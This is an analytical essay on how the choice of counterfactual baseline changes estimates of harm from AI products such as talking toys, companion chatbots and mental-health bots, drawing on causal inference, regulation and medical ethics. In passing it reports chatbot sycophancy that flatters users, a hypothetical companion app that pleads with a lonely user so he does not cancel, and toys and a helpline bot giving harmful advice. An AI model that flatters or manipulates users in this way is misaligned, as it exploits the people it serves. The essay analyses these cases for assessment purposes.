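# Choosing the Counterfactual Baseline When Assessing Harms from a New AI Product

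## What a baseline is and why harm estimates depend on it

The harm a product does is the difference between how people fare with it and how they would have fared without it. The situation without the product is the counterfactual baseline. For AI products, the baseline is seldom obvious. The same chatbot can replace a friend, a website, a therapist or almost nothing, and the estimated harm can shrink, grow or become a benefit depending on which of these the assessor assumes.

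Suppose a four-year-old spends an hour a day playing with a stuffed animal that uses a language model to talk. Common Sense Media's *AI in the Toy Box* (2026), a survey by a US nonprofit that reviews media for families, found that nearly half of parents had bought a talking AI toy like this or considered it. Is that hour of play bad for the child?

An hour with an AI toy may well be good for a young child compared with an hour of videos on a tablet, because she talks, makes things up and moves around the room. Toy makers like this comparison, and Curio's *Screen-Free Play*, the company's pitch to parents who feel guilty about screens, relies on it. The toy looks poor compared with an hour of conversation with her father, who notices when she is upset and knows what happened at nursery that morning. The University of Cambridge's *Report calls for AI toy safety standards to protect young children*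 (2026) warns that a toy can misread a child's feelings, leaving her without comfort from either the toy or an adult. The comparison with an hour alone with wooden blocks is harder to judge, because the toy answers her, but with the blocks she has to invent both sides of the conversation, which may be worth more. If she would otherwise have done nothing, strapped into a car seat in traffic, the toy could be purely beneficial, unless boredom is also useful to her.

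These verdicts are guesses, and the physician Dana Suskind writes that nobody has yet run a randomized trial of such toys. But the verdict changes across the four comparisons even though the toy stays the same. Common Sense Media warns, as reported by LexisNexis, that AI toys "at best supplement these experiences and at worst replace them". Whether a toy supplements or replaces them depends on the baseline, which is what the child would do without the toy.

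The displaced activity is what the child would have done with the hour. It is a fact about her household, whether or not anyone knows it. An assessor chooses the baseline, and may choose the displaced activity or, for good or bad reasons, something else.

Absolute risk is the total risk with the product in use, such as the chance that the child hears something frightening during the hour. Marginal risk is the difference between that and the risk under a baseline, so it can be negative, and it is undefined until someone states the baseline. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI, say that marginal risk is generally easier to measure than absolute risk. That seems right for catastrophes, which are rare and leave little data for estimating an absolute probability. The reverse may be true for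 toys, because anyone can buy one and count the bad answers, but nobody has a count for whatever activity the toy replaced.

### The half of the comparison that nobody observes

The statistician Paul Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, put the underlying point in a line: "the effect of a cause is always relative to another cause". Write t for a treatment and c for the control, meaning whatever happens instead. A person u has two potential outcomes, Y(u, t) if she gets the treatment and Y(u, c) if she gets the control. The effect of t on her, relative to c, is

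Y(u, t) − Y(u, c).

Replace c with some other alternative and the effect changes, though Y(u, t) hasn't moved.

We can only ever observe one of the two numbers for any one person. Holland called this the fundamental problem of causal inference. In his example, a fourth grader spends a year on either a new arithmetic program or the standard one, so she has a test score for the program she took and none for the other. A researcher could give the child the toy this month, take it away next month and compare, but would have to assume that the child would respond the same way in either month and that having the toy in the first month doesn't affect the second. Those assumptions, which are usually safe for a light switch, are not safe for a four-year-old who is learning to talk and has grown fond of the toy.

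So researchers estimate an average effect rather than an individual one. Some children get the toy, others get something else, and the difference between the two groups' mean outcomes estimates the average effect. Ideally, children are assigned to the groups at random, because families who buy AI toys presumably differ from families who don't (in income, in how tired the parents are, in what they think of screens), and those differences would look like effects of the toy. The control condition is what the comparison group does or receives in place of the product, and the experiment measures the toy's effect only relative to that condition. Careful statistical analysis of the experiment can't establish whether the control condition resembles what children ordinarily do with that time.

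The choice of baseline can greatly change an estimated effect. *Group-Based Interventions for Posttraumatic Stress Disorder* (Whelan, Griffin and colleagues, 2026) pooled research on group therapy and sorted the results by what the comparison group received. Across all comparisons, group therapy reduced symptoms moderately, with a standardized effect of 0.63. The effect was large when the comparison was minimal attention or a wait-list control (people who are promised the treatment later and receive nothing in the meantime). It was weaker, and not statistically distinguishable from zero, when the comparison was usual treatment or the same therapy given one-to-one. Each result comes from different trials with different patients, so the control condition may not explain the whole difference. Still, a reader who saw only the wait-list result would judge group therapy very differently from one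 who saw only the comparison with one-to-one treatment.

Averages also hide people. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, imagine a disease that kills half of those who go untreated. One drug cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest. Another cures 80% and kills 20%. Either way 80% of patients survive, and a trial against no treatment would find the same average gain of 30 percentage points for both. But the drug that only cures or does nothing has harmed nobody, while the other has killed 10% of all patients who would have lived without it, and made up for them by saving 40% who would have died. The general rule is

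average effect = expected benefit − expected harm,

with both terms on the right measured against the same default action, which is Richens and colleagues' name for a baseline. A trial delivers the left-hand side. Splitting it into the two terms on the right takes a causal model of who responds and how. A toy that drew out shy children and set back talkative ones by the same amount would show an average effect of zero, and "no effect" would be a poor description of it.

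Some philosophers doubt that the individual comparison has an answer. Adam Wingårdh, whose abstract appears in LSE's *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026), argues that in most ordinary cases of harm it is neither true that the victim would have been better off otherwise nor true that he wouldn't. If so, the problem is more serious for claims about a particular user, the kind lawsuits depend on, than for comparisons between groups.

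### Three questions that need different baselines

People who disagree about whether an AI product is harmful are often answering different questions. They may be asking whether the product is dangerous in itself (the danger question), whether it makes its users worse off than they would have been without it (the adoption question), or whether its makers could have designed it better (the design question).

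Answering the danger question requires either a fixed standard of what is acceptable or a baseline in which the same child spends the same hour with no toy and no substitute. Common Sense Media (2026) was asking this question when its testers judged 27% of AI toys' outputs inappropriate for children, including material on self-harm. That figure doesn't compare the toys with a tablet or a parent. It also depends on what the testers said to the toys, so it may differ from the share a child would hear in ordinary use. Elizabeth Harman's philosophical account of harm is also non-comparative. It holds that to harm someone is to cause him pain, disease, disability or some other bad state, regardless of how he would otherwise have fared. Richens and colleagues reply that causation itself involves a comparison, since the usual way to show that the toy caused a child's distress is to show that she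 would have been calm without it. That seems right, but this comparison requires only imagining the toy's absence, without deciding what the child would have done instead.

When the question is whether to adopt the toy, the baseline is the activity it displaces, so the rate of bad answers alone can't show whether the child is better or worse off. A toy that gives some bad answers may still leave her better off if she would otherwise have spent the hour on something worse. If the hour comes out of the time she spends talking with her father, she can be worse off even when every answer is good.

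The design question is how the product compares with another version the maker could have sold instead, such as the same toy with a stricter filter or one that sends an upset child to a grown-up. A toy can be better than the tablet and still do badly in this comparison if the better version would have cost a few cents more.

Medical researchers have been through much the same confusion. *The Selection of Comparators for Randomized Controlled Trials of Health-Related Behavioral Interventions* (Freedland, King and colleagues, 2019), the report of a panel convened by the US National Institutes of Health, sorts control conditions by the question each one helps answer. Researchers use no treatment or a wait list to find out whether an intervention works at all, usual care or a rival treatment to find out how it compares with a realistic alternative, and a version with one ingredient missing to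 find out how or why it works. The match with the questions about AI products is close but not perfect, since knowing which ingredient produces the effect is only part of knowing what a maker should have done. The panel's more useful finding is that disagreements over the comparison group are often disagreements over what the trial is for. When the parties settle them by swapping one control for another, the trial may no longer answer its original question.

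### Tappin's argument

Ben Tappin's mid-2026 essay *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial* gives the clearest recent account of how the purpose of an assessment determines its baseline. It opens with a study in *Science* which concluded that sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter and agree, is harmful. People who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic model became more convinced they were right than people who discussed it with a non-sycophantic one. Tappin thinks the experiment is well designed for measuring the effect of more or less sycophancy, which is the design question. But he objects to treating the result as an answer to the adoption question, because people who don't discuss a quarrel with a chatbot may well discuss it with a spouse or friend, and spouses and friends also flatter.

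His general argument is that a chatbot's effect depends on what would have happened without it. Similarly, the same drug can look beneficial against a placebo and useless against the existing treatment. The correct comparison therefore depends on the goal. If the goal is to learn what chatbot use does to individuals and society, he argues, the correct comparison is whatever people would have been doing otherwise.

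Asking what the spread of chatbots has done to people means asking how the actual world differs from one in which chatbots didn't spread and people did whatever they would have done instead. If a user would never have seen a therapist, comparing the chatbot with a skilled therapist answers a different question.

Work on formal definitions of harm also supports the claim that no baseline is correct in itself. Richens and colleagues define harm mathematically but leave the default action for the user of the definition to choose, arguing that no single default suits every situation. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) take a similar approach in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*. They describe a hospital whose AI system reads brain scans more accurately than people do overall but misses one patient's operable tumor, and the patient dies. The family compares this outcome with a human reading, which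 would probably have caught the tumor. The hospital says that using the system is the best policy, and that only outcomes possible under that policy count. Beckers and colleagues treat this as a dispute about the default, and consider it a merit of their definition that it identifies the source of the disagreement.

Tappin admits that his conclusion leaves the assessor with a hard job. For a drug, the alternative is usually another treatment for the same condition. For an everyday chatbot, it is anything else a person might do with the time, and most of the evidence needed to identify it doesn't exist yet. The baseline is also unclear in law. The European Union's AI Act bans manipulative AI techniques that lead people into "a decision that they would not have otherwise taken", where significant harm results or is reasonably likely. Tappin could find no definition of "otherwise" in the Act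 or its guidelines. It could mean no AI at all, a different version of the same AI, or the other sources a person might have consulted.

### When the status quo is bad

The main objection to this approach is that almost any product will look acceptable if the status quo is bad enough. If the child would otherwise have spent the hour watching the worst videos on a video site, then a toy that occasionally talks about self-harm passes the test. Worse, the standard is lowest for the children with the fewest good alternatives, who most need it to be high.

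Philosophers call the pure form of this the preemption problem. Richens and colleagues describe a case in which Alice robs Bob of his golf clubs, but Eve would have robbed him a moment later anyway. Bob is no worse off than he would have been without Alice's robbery, so a simple comparison implies that Alice did him no harm, which almost nobody believes. They address this by holding Eve's conduct fixed at what it actually was (she stole nothing) and comparing Bob with a Bob whom nobody robs. But they also describe a case in which Alice painlessly shoots a captive Bob because Eve is about to torture him to death. This case can have exactly the same causal structure as a robbery that prevents a worse robbery, yet most people want Eve's plans to count here. Harm can be calculated against either baseline, but the calculation doesn't determine which baseline is relevant.

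The right baseline seems to depend partly on what one party owes another. Richens and colleagues note that Alice does Bob no harm by failing to give him golf clubs, unless she is the clerk in a shop where he has already paid for them. Similarly, the baseline for a toy company might be what it owes a four-year-old, regardless of how the video site would have affected her.

A defender of Tappin's view can reply that finding a product leaves its users no worse off answers only the adoption question and leaves the danger and design questions open. A toy may be better than autoplay and still not deserve approval. This reply works as long as people keep the questions apart, and a company selling a product has reasons not to. Williams and colleagues worry about AI developers who measure their own risk against their competitors' models, since the least careful developer then sets the standard for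 everyone. They find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it relax safety measures because a rival has killed more passengers. They also describe a worker who spends a career in five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Each mine's operator could truthfully say that the worker would have fallen ill without that mine's dust, but courts in some jurisdictions would hold all of them liable.

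## The baselines an assessor can choose, and who decides

An assessor can compare a new product with any of six baselines: no product, the present situation, the present situation projected forward, what the user would have used instead, the best design the maker could feasibly have sold, or what people are entitled to. Regulators, courts and doctors have argued over all six for decades in disputes about refineries, cigarettes, trains and drug trials. Much of what they worked out applies to AI products.

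### No product, and the present situation

The simplest baseline removes the product and puts nothing in its place. It suits a researcher who first wants to know whether the product has any effect. If lonely people feel just as lonely after using a chatbot as after sitting in a quiet room, there is little point in comparing the chatbot with a friend. But people rarely do nothing with the time a product would have taken. An assessor who uses this baseline will therefore credit the product with benefits that almost any pastime would have brought, and blame it for harms the user would have met elsewhere.

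The US National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 requires federal agencies to study the effects of a major project before they approve it, and "no action" is one of the options they study. The Council on Environmental Quality's *Forty Most Asked Questions Concerning CEQ's National Environmental Policy Act Regulations* (1981), guidance from the White House office that advises agencies on the law, gives the phrase two meanings. For a proposed new project, no action means that the project isn't built. When an agency is revising an existing plan, such as one for managing public land, no action means that the current management continues. The guidance calls imagining the land with no management at all "a useless academic exercise".

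Both meanings of "no action" apply to AI products. For a talking toy that is not yet on sale, it means the toy is not released. For an update to a chatbot that millions of people already use, it means the old version keeps running. A developer who compares the new version with the old one can learn whether the update made things worse, but not whether the chatbot was already harming people.

Under the same guidance, agencies were to count what other people would predictably do if the agency did nothing. If refusing permission for a railroad would lead someone to build a road and send trucks down it, the trucks belong in the "no action" analysis. Similarly, if a school turns down an AI tutor and its pupils predictably take their homework to a free chatbot, their use of the chatbot is part of what happens without the tutor.

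Some assessors prefer the present situation as a baseline because they can measure it. California's Supreme Court required this baseline in a 2010 case about an oil refinery near Los Angeles, ruling that the refinery's new project had to be compared with what its boilers actually emitted. The local air regulator had instead compared the project with the emissions that existing permits allowed. Because the refinery didn't normally run all its boilers at the permitted maximum, that comparison hid a real increase in pollution.

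Aviation & Airport Development Law's *The California Supreme Court Clarifies Environmental Review Baselines* (2010) compares that ruling with an earlier one about hydroelectric dams whose licenses were up for renewal. Conservation groups wanted a comparison with the river as it would have been without the dams. The court called this a "theoretical reconstruction" and accepted the existing river, dams included, as the baseline. That is reasonable if the decision is only about the next license, but it means that no renewal review ever counts the damage from the original dam. An assessor who measures the fifth version of a companion chatbot against its users' current habits has the same problem, since the first four versions may have caused some of those habits.

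The United States recently made its rules on baselines much less detailed. The Council on Environmental Quality's *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) finalized the removal of the government-wide regulations, after the council concluded that it probably lacked the authority to bind other agencies. The council has also withdrawn its 1981 guidance. The statute remains in force, and an Interior Department rule in the Federal Register (2026) restates its current requirements. Since Congress amended the statute in 2023, agencies that study a "no action" alternative must also analyze the environmental damage that doing nothing would cause. AI developers likewise ask regulators to consider the harm of refusing to approve a product.

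### The present projected forward

An assessor who uses the present situation as the baseline predicts that nothing would have changed without the product. That prediction is wrong where a harm was already growing or shrinking. Officials who claim compensation for oil spills and chemical leaks routinely face this problem. The Joint Assessment Team's *Baseline* (2003), a presentation on the US rules, defines the baseline as the condition a natural resource would be in today if the release had never happened, which may differ from its condition the day before the release. Suppose a marsh was already shrinking because of lawful dredging when a tanker spilled oil on it. The polluter owes compensation for the difference between the oiled marsh and the smaller, clean marsh that would have existed by now. Similarly, if teenagers were already becoming lonelier, an assessor who compared this year's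 teenagers with those of 2021 would blame chatbots for a trend that began before chatbots arrived.

Governments use the projected baseline when they weigh the costs and benefits of new rules. US agencies follow Circular A-4, from the Office of Management and Budget. The Biden administration replaced the 2003 version in November 2023, but an executive order from the White House (2025) directed the budget office to revoke the replacement and reinstate the 2003 text, which is now in force. The 2003 text tells agencies to assess as best they can how the world would look without the proposed action, accounting for changes in markets, the effects of other regulations and how far companies will comply with them. An agency may forecast that the future will resemble the present, but it must treat that as a forecast. EPA (2017), the US environmental agency's guidance for its own analysts, uses nearly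 the same definition. The European Commission's *Better Regulation Guidelines* (2021) also ask how a problem would develop with no change of policy, counting laws that legislators have already adopted.

Existing law complicates the forecast. Part of a new rule may repeat what a statute already requires, while the rest is the agency's addition. An analyst who uses the world before the statute as the baseline attributes all the costs and benefits to the rule, while one who uses the world after the statute attributes only those of the additions. GW Regulatory Studies Center (2023), comparing the two versions of the circular, explains that agencies may use the later baseline for the parts where they had discretion, if they can separate those parts. AI companies face a version of this choice when they describe their safety work. Since January 2026, California has required companion chatbots to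 have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, so a company that claims the protocol as a benefit of its product is using a baseline from before the law.

The 2003 circular also describes the environmental agency's 1998 revision of its rules on disposing of PCBs (toxic industrial chemicals), for which the analysts couldn't settle on one baseline and used several. One assumed that everybody followed the literal text of the 1979 rule, and another reflected how the agency had actually been applying it. The estimated costs differed substantially depending on the baseline. As in the refinery case, what people do can differ from what the rules say, and an assessor who substitutes one for the other can make an effect appear or disappear.

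Projection gives the assessor too much freedom. An assessor can make almost any product look good by forecasting a bleak enough world without it, or make its effects seem to disappear by forecasting that a rival would have released the same thing a month later. Forecasts about AI are especially uncertain. Few people in 2021 would have guessed what help would be available to a lonely person or a struggling pupil by 2026.

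### The user's next-best alternative

If the question is whether people should adopt a product, the natural baseline is what each of them would otherwise have used. Congress wrote a similar baseline into the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act of 2009. A company that wants to sell a new tobacco product must show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that allowing it is "appropriate for the protection of the public health". The agency must consider the effect on both users and non-users, including whether the product would make existing tobacco users more or less likely to quit and non-users more or less likely to start.

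In effect, the test gives different people different baselines. For a smoker who switches to e-cigarettes, the baseline is smoking, and the new product is probably a benefit. For a teenager who would never have smoked, the baseline is no nicotine, and the same product is a harm. It also harms a smoker who was about to quit altogether but now vapes instead. As a hypothetical example, if vaping did a fifth of the damage of smoking, each smoker who switched would avoid four-fifths of a smoker's harm, and each new user would take on one-fifth. The harm to four teenagers who started vaping would then cancel out the benefit to one adult who switched.

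The FDA has gone further with flavored e-cigarettes by adding a second baseline, a less tempting version of the same product. It refused many applications because the makers hadn't shown that fruit and dessert flavors helped adult smokers more than tobacco flavor did, and the flavors plainly appealed to young people. In *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments* (2025), the US Supreme Court rejected the manufacturers' complaint that the agency had unfairly changed its requirements during the application process.

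Some users of companion chatbots would otherwise have spent the evening drinking alone, and others would have spent it with friends. A company that reports the average change in its users' loneliness combines these two groups and probably leaves out the friends, who also lost company. US law does not require a company to account for these different effects before selling a general-purpose chatbot.

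The term "next-best alternative" can mislead because economists rank alternatives by what the user would choose, which may have little to do with what is good for her. A four-year-old's second choice after the talking toy is probably the tablet. Blocks within reach might be better for her, but they don't enter the comparison if she wouldn't have picked them up. Using the same standard for every user avoids this problem.

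### Existing systems and better designs

European transport regulators have a standard called GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good". As Williams and colleagues describe it, a new system must not be more dangerous than the existing state of the art. A railway engineer applying it picks a comparable line already in service, estimates its risk to passengers, and shows that the new line's overall risk is no higher. "Globally" means that the engineer may trade one hazard against another. For example, a driverless train could trap passengers' coats in its doors slightly more often if it also ran through fewer red signals. Some proposals for self-driving cars use the same idea.

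Under GAMAB, regulators don't have to decide how many deaths are acceptable, and the standard rises as trains get safer. But it needs a comparable system, which a genuinely new product may lack. It also limits the risk of each system but not how many people use it. Williams and colleagues point out that accidental harms, such as bad health advice from a chatbot, probably grow with the number of users. A chatbot that is as safe per conversation as its predecessor but holds ten times as many conversations will do about ten times as much damage, unless the extra conversations replace equally risky ones. European railway standards describe another method, which limits absolute risk instead of comparing new trains with existing ones. It starts from the lowest natural death rate in the population, that of older children and teenagers, and permits a new system to add only a small fraction to it.

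A product can be at least as safe as what exists and still be much less safe than it needed to be. American product liability law is stricter. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), an influential summary that many state courts follow, defines a design as defective if a "reasonable alternative design" would have reduced the product's foreseeable risks and leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe. The injured person usually has to identify the alternative and show that it was feasible when the company sold the product. The court then weighs the alternative's safety against its cost and any loss of usefulness. Some states are more flexible. California, for example, also lets a claimant win by showing that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect.

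Courts applying this law compare the product with an alternative design, so a company gains little by proving that its customers were better off with the chatbot than without it. The user's other options still matter, because the claimant must also show that the defect caused the injury. Suppose a chatbot gave someone dangerous instructions, and her family's lawyers argue that a safer version would have refused. The company can answer that she would have found the same instructions on a web forum within minutes. A judge who accepts that answer has used the alternative design to decide whether the product was defective and the user's next-best alternative to decide whether the defect caused the injury.

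*Garcia v. Character Technologies* raised these issues for a companion chatbot. A Florida mother sued the company after her 14-year-old son, who had spent months talking to characters on its app, killed himself. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed her product liability claims to proceed where they concerned the app's design, such as its lack of proper age checks, rather than the ideas in the conversations. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so the court never ruled on which alternative design was the right comparison.

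Software makes alternatives unusually easy to test. Engineers can run the same model with a stricter filter on thousands of recorded conversations and count the differences. But there are endlessly many possible filters. The Council on Environmental Quality faced the same problem with proposals to set aside parts of a national forest as wilderness, since the share could be any percentage. It suggested analyzing a range of examples, such as 0, 10, 30, 50, 70, 90 and 100 percent. An assessor could likewise test a few settings of a chatbot's filter, from permissive to strict.

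The alternative also has to be something a company could sell. In one sycophancy experiment that Tappin discusses, the researchers instructed the non-sycophantic chatbot to regard the user's actions as unreasonable, unjustified and morally unacceptable. This isolates the effect of flattery quite well, but it is weak evidence of a reasonable alternative design, because hardly anyone would pay for a chatbot that condemned them whatever they had done.

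Sometimes a product has no safer version because the harm comes from what people want in it. The *Restatement* allows for a few products, such as the exploding cigar, that are so dangerous and so nearly useless that a court may find them defective even without a safer alternative. A court would probably not put a companion chatbot in that class, since many of its users value it, so a harm that is inseparable from the companionship may go uncounted.

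Under the European Union's new Product Liability Directive, the baseline is instead the safety that a person is "entitled to expect" or that the law requires, and a product that falls short of it is defective. The directive covers software, including AI systems, and applies to products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026. The existence of a better product doesn't by itself prove a defect, though feasible alternatives will presumably still matter as evidence.

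### The care people get and the care they are owed

The fullest argument about what people are owed took place in medicine. By 1994, researchers in the United States and France had shown that an intensive course of AZT cut the rate at which mothers passed HIV to their babies from roughly 25% to 8%. Women took it during pregnancy and received it through a drip during labor, and their babies took it for six weeks. The drugs cost about $800 for each mother and child, far more than most of the countries with the worst epidemics could pay. So researchers set up trials in Africa, Asia and the Caribbean to test a shorter, cheaper course, and in many of them the control group received a placebo.

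Peter Lurie and Sidney Wolfe, of the advocacy group Public Citizen, attacked these trials in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in September 1997, in *Unethical Trials of Interventions to Reduce Perinatal Transmission of the Human Immunodeficiency Virus in Developing Countries*. They counted 15 trials that withheld effective drugs from some or all of the women, nine of them funded by the US government. Researchers could never have run such a trial in America, where every participant would have received AZT. The trials' defenders said that the placebo group was getting the local standard of care, which was no treatment. Lurie and Wolfe answered that no doctor had ever judged this to be the right care. They said governments provided no treatment because they couldn't afford the drug companies' prices, and researchers who had the drug should not treat that as a medical standard. They wanted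 the trials to compare the short course with the full one.

Harold Varmus and David Satcher, who ran the US National Institutes of Health and the Centers for Disease Control, defended the trials in the same journal two weeks later. They argued that a health ministry needed to know whether the short course was better than what its patients were getting, and by how much. If a trial showed only that the short course was worse than the full one, a ministry that couldn't afford the full one might still not know this. The American results couldn't replace a placebo group either, because many of the women in the trials were anemic or malnourished and most would breastfeed, which can transmit the virus. Defenders also argued that the women who got the placebo were no worse off than if the researchers had never come.

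In February 1998 a placebo-controlled trial in Thailand found that the short course roughly halved transmission, from about 19% to 9%, and other trials then dropped their placebo groups. The result was as clear as Varmus and Satcher's side had promised. But some babies in the placebo group got infections that the full course would probably have prevented, as Lurie and Wolfe had warned.

The philosopher Alex London showed in *The Ambiguity and the Exigency* (2000) that the two camps were using "standard of care" in different senses. The phrase can mean what doctors provide, which London calls the de facto standard, or what medical experts judge to be effective, the de jure standard. Either can be set by the local community or by the world, which makes four possible standards. Defenders of the placebo mostly relied on what local doctors provided, while their critics relied on what experts anywhere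 knew to work.

London thought both camps had neglected a third standard, what experts would judge effective under local conditions. By this standard, a drug still counts as effective when a clinic can't afford it, but experts can have real doubts about whether a treatment will work in a particular place. For example, a regimen that requires a drip during labor may do little for women who give birth at home. Whether a placebo is acceptable then depends on evidence about the setting. It isn't enough to show that participants would otherwise have got nothing, or that Americans get AZT.

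Companies and researchers often say that a mental health chatbot is "better than nothing", and London's distinctions apply to the claim almost unchanged. As a statement about the care people currently get, it may well be true. Therapists are scarce, and Tappin grants that for some people the real alternative to a chatbot is months of waiting. A health service deciding whether to offer the chatbot tomorrow to people on its waiting list needs exactly that comparison. But a trial against nothing can't show that the chatbot is adequate care, because "nothing" describes what the service provides rather than what a depressed person needs. A stricter test would compare the chatbot with what experts think would work in the same town at a similar cost, perhaps a self-help workbook with a weekly call from a trained volunteer. A comparison with the best psychotherapist in the country would be stricter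 still, but it is irrelevant for most patients.

When an assessor compares a chatbot with no help at all, it also matters who is responsible for the lack of help. In 2023 the US National Eating Disorders Association announced that it would close its human-staffed helpline, while a chatbot called Tessa remained available. It took Tessa offline within weeks, after users reported receiving weight-loss advice from it. Had the association kept Tessa running after the helpline closed, it could have said truthfully that Tessa was the only help some callers could reach through the association, but its own decision would have caused that. An organization that removes a better alternative isn't entitled to use the absence of that alternative as the baseline for its chatbot. This objection is weaker against a software company that didn't create the waiting lists, though such a company still claims that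 its chatbot is adequate if it markets it as therapy.

### What "otherwise" means in the AI Act

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act, which bans manipulative AI, does not define "otherwise", and this is probably the most consequential gap of its kind in AI law. Companies that break the ban risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover, and the ban can apply even when nobody intended the manipulation. Tappin knew of no major enforcement case by mid-2026, so the first cases may settle what "otherwise" means.

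The AI Act's wording closely follows the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, which protects consumers from tricks that impair their judgment and so lead them to buy what they otherwise wouldn't. The obvious comparison there is with the same shop selling the same goods without the trick, rather than with the customer not shopping at all. The AI Act has the same structure, since the technique must first impair a person's ability to make an informed decision and "thereby" cause the decision. That suggests comparing the system with the same system minus the manipulative technique, which is a design baseline.

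Suppose a lonely man tries to cancel an expensive companion app, but the chatbot pleads with him not to abandon it, and he stays and spends all his savings. If he would have cancelled had the same app not pleaded, the pleading caused his decision to stay. Comparing his case with a world without AI gives the same answer, but it would give that answer for every purchase made in the app, whether or not the app manipulated the buyer, so the word "otherwise" would exclude nothing. Comparing the app with others he might have used gives a perverse result. If they all plead, he would have stayed with one of them anyway, so manipulation would become harder to ban as it became more common.

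The design reading seems best for these reasons, but the Act also requires significant harm, or a reasonable likelihood of it. Judging that means comparing the man's life after staying with his life after leaving. If he would have moved straight to a casino website, a company's lawyers will say so. A court that used a design baseline to judge the technique would still have to decide whether to take the casino into account when assessing harm.

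### Who picks, and what each gains

Outside court, whoever runs the assessment usually picks the baseline, and for AI products that is often the developer. Williams and colleagues list several baselines that developers can use, including human performance, the models available in some earlier year, the company's own previous model and a competitor's model. Each is defensible for some purpose. But safeguards take money and time, and a company that compares itself with a careless competitor can get by with fewer of them. Several developers' safety frameworks leave room for this. The choice of baseline can also help with marketing, as when a toy maker compares its toy with a tablet, which parents already feel bad about. Developers also hold the usage records and the old versions of their models, so outsiders often can't run the comparison they would prefer.

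Environmental review took part of this choice away from the applicant. The 1981 guidance from the Council on Environmental Quality required agencies to study alternatives that were practical and feasible, "rather than simply desirable from the standpoint of the applicant", and to analyze them in about as much depth as the proposal. Agencies also had to study reasonable alternatives that the applicant couldn't carry out. Under such a rule, a toy company would have to examine blocks and library story hours as carefully as tablets.

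Regulators also have an interest in which baseline they choose. An agency can help its rule pass a cost-benefit test by forecasting that the harm will get much worse without it, or help justify repealing a rule by forecasting that the harm will fade by itself. US agencies have a poor record on baselines. The Mercatus Center, a research institute at George Mason University that is generally skeptical of regulation, gave the baselines in their analyses from 2008 to 2010 an average grade of 2.4 out of 5. For four of the 72 rules, the agency gave no clear baseline, and for another 15 it asserted one without any evidence. Those figures are old and come from a critic, but outside checks on environmental reviews, one kind of government analysis, have since weakened. In 2025 the Supreme Court told lower courts to give agencies "substantial deference" in these reviews, which the Council on Environmental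 Quality noted approvingly when it removed its regulations.

Comparing a product with a waiting list gives researchers a cheaper experiment and often a larger effect. A waiting list costs almost nothing to run, whereas a comparison with human therapists means paying the therapists. Convenience also explains some odd comparisons. The sycophancy study found that chatbots affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, but according to Tappin, those humans were advice columnists and largely anonymous strangers on Reddit. Their judgments are public, plentiful and already in writing. The chatbot probably replaces someone closer, such as a sister whom a woman phones about a quarrel with her husband, and that advice is private and unrecorded.

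As a partial remedy, Circular A-4 advises agencies to consider reporting costs and benefits against each baseline when more than one is reasonable and the choice would significantly change the result. EPA makes analysts responsible for raising questions about the baseline early in the work on a rule. Once the estimates are in, everyone can see which baseline favors whom, and it becomes much harder to argue about the choice on its merits.

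## Finding out what a new AI product replaces

To compare a product with whatever it displaced, an assessor has to find out what that was. Researchers have good records of how people's web searches change when they start using chatbots, but very few of changes in their phone calls, sleep or evenings with friends.

### The diversion ratio

Economists who study mergers have a measure for this. When one supermarket chain wants to buy another, a competition authority may ask shoppers where they would go if their usual store were closed. The fraction who would go to a particular rival is the diversion ratio to that rival. For a new product the idea runs the other way, and the diversion ratio is the share of the product's use that is drawn from one particular alternative:

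diversion ratio = (use of the alternative without the product − use of it with the product) ÷ use of the product.

Suppose the residents of a small town spend 100 hours a week with a new chatbot. Because of it, they spend 35 fewer hours on search engines, 15 fewer on a homework website, 10 fewer talking to friends, and 40 fewer dozing or staring out of the window. The diversion ratios are 0.35, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.40. An analyst who looked only at websites would miss the half of the chatbot's use that replaced time with friends and idle time.

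A week has a fixed number of hours, so the ratios must add up to one if the list covers everything people do, including sleep. But a single ratio can be below zero or above one. If the residents used the chatbot for 100 hours to answer questions that used to take 250 hours of searching, the ratio for search engines would be 2.5. If they spent the 150 hours they saved watching television, the ratio for television would be −1.5. A negative ratio means that people do more of something because of the product, so the two are complements rather than substitutes.

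The ratio also depends on whether it is counted in questions or minutes, because one long conversation with a chatbot can replace ten short searches. Neither unit gives extra weight to important conversations, such as the ten minutes in which someone would have told her sister that she was frightened.

### Ways of estimating it

The first number in the formula, use of the alternative without the product, is always the difficult one because nobody observes it for people who have the product.

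The cheapest method is a second-choice survey, which asks people who have just used the product what they would have done if it had been unavailable, and counts their answers. This covers offline activities, and "nothing" can be one of the answers. But the question is hypothetical, and someone who would have spent the evening drinking may not say so. The baseline also depends on the wording. Many people asked what they would have done without this chatbot will name another chatbot, but if asked what they would have done had there been no chatbots, they may name Google or a friend. The first wording favors a company that wants its product to look harmless, because it compares the product with similar ones.

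Time-use diaries record what people did, so they don't depend on hypothetical questions. For the American Time Use Survey, interviewers ask one person per household what they did the previous day, starting at 4 a.m., and where and with whom they did it. The economist Scott Wallsten used these diaries in *What Are We Not Doing When We're Online* (2013) to estimate something close to diversion ratios for online leisure. Each extra minute online was associated with 0.29 fewer minutes of other leisure (about half of that was television and video, and 0.05 was socializing in person), 0.27 fewer of work and 0.12 fewer of sleep, with smaller losses from travel, housework and education. These are correlations, because each person describes only one day and can't be compared with themselves before they went online. Diaries also mostly record one activity at a time, so five minutes spent asking a chatbot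 about a sauce will be recorded as cooking.

Repeated prompts on a phone can catch activities as short as five minutes. Several times a day, at random moments, an app asks what the person is doing and who she is with. If she is talking to a chatbot, the app can ask what she would otherwise be doing while the answer is still fresh. But people tire of the prompts, and they probably ignore them most when they are busy with other people, which may be the activity researchers care about most.

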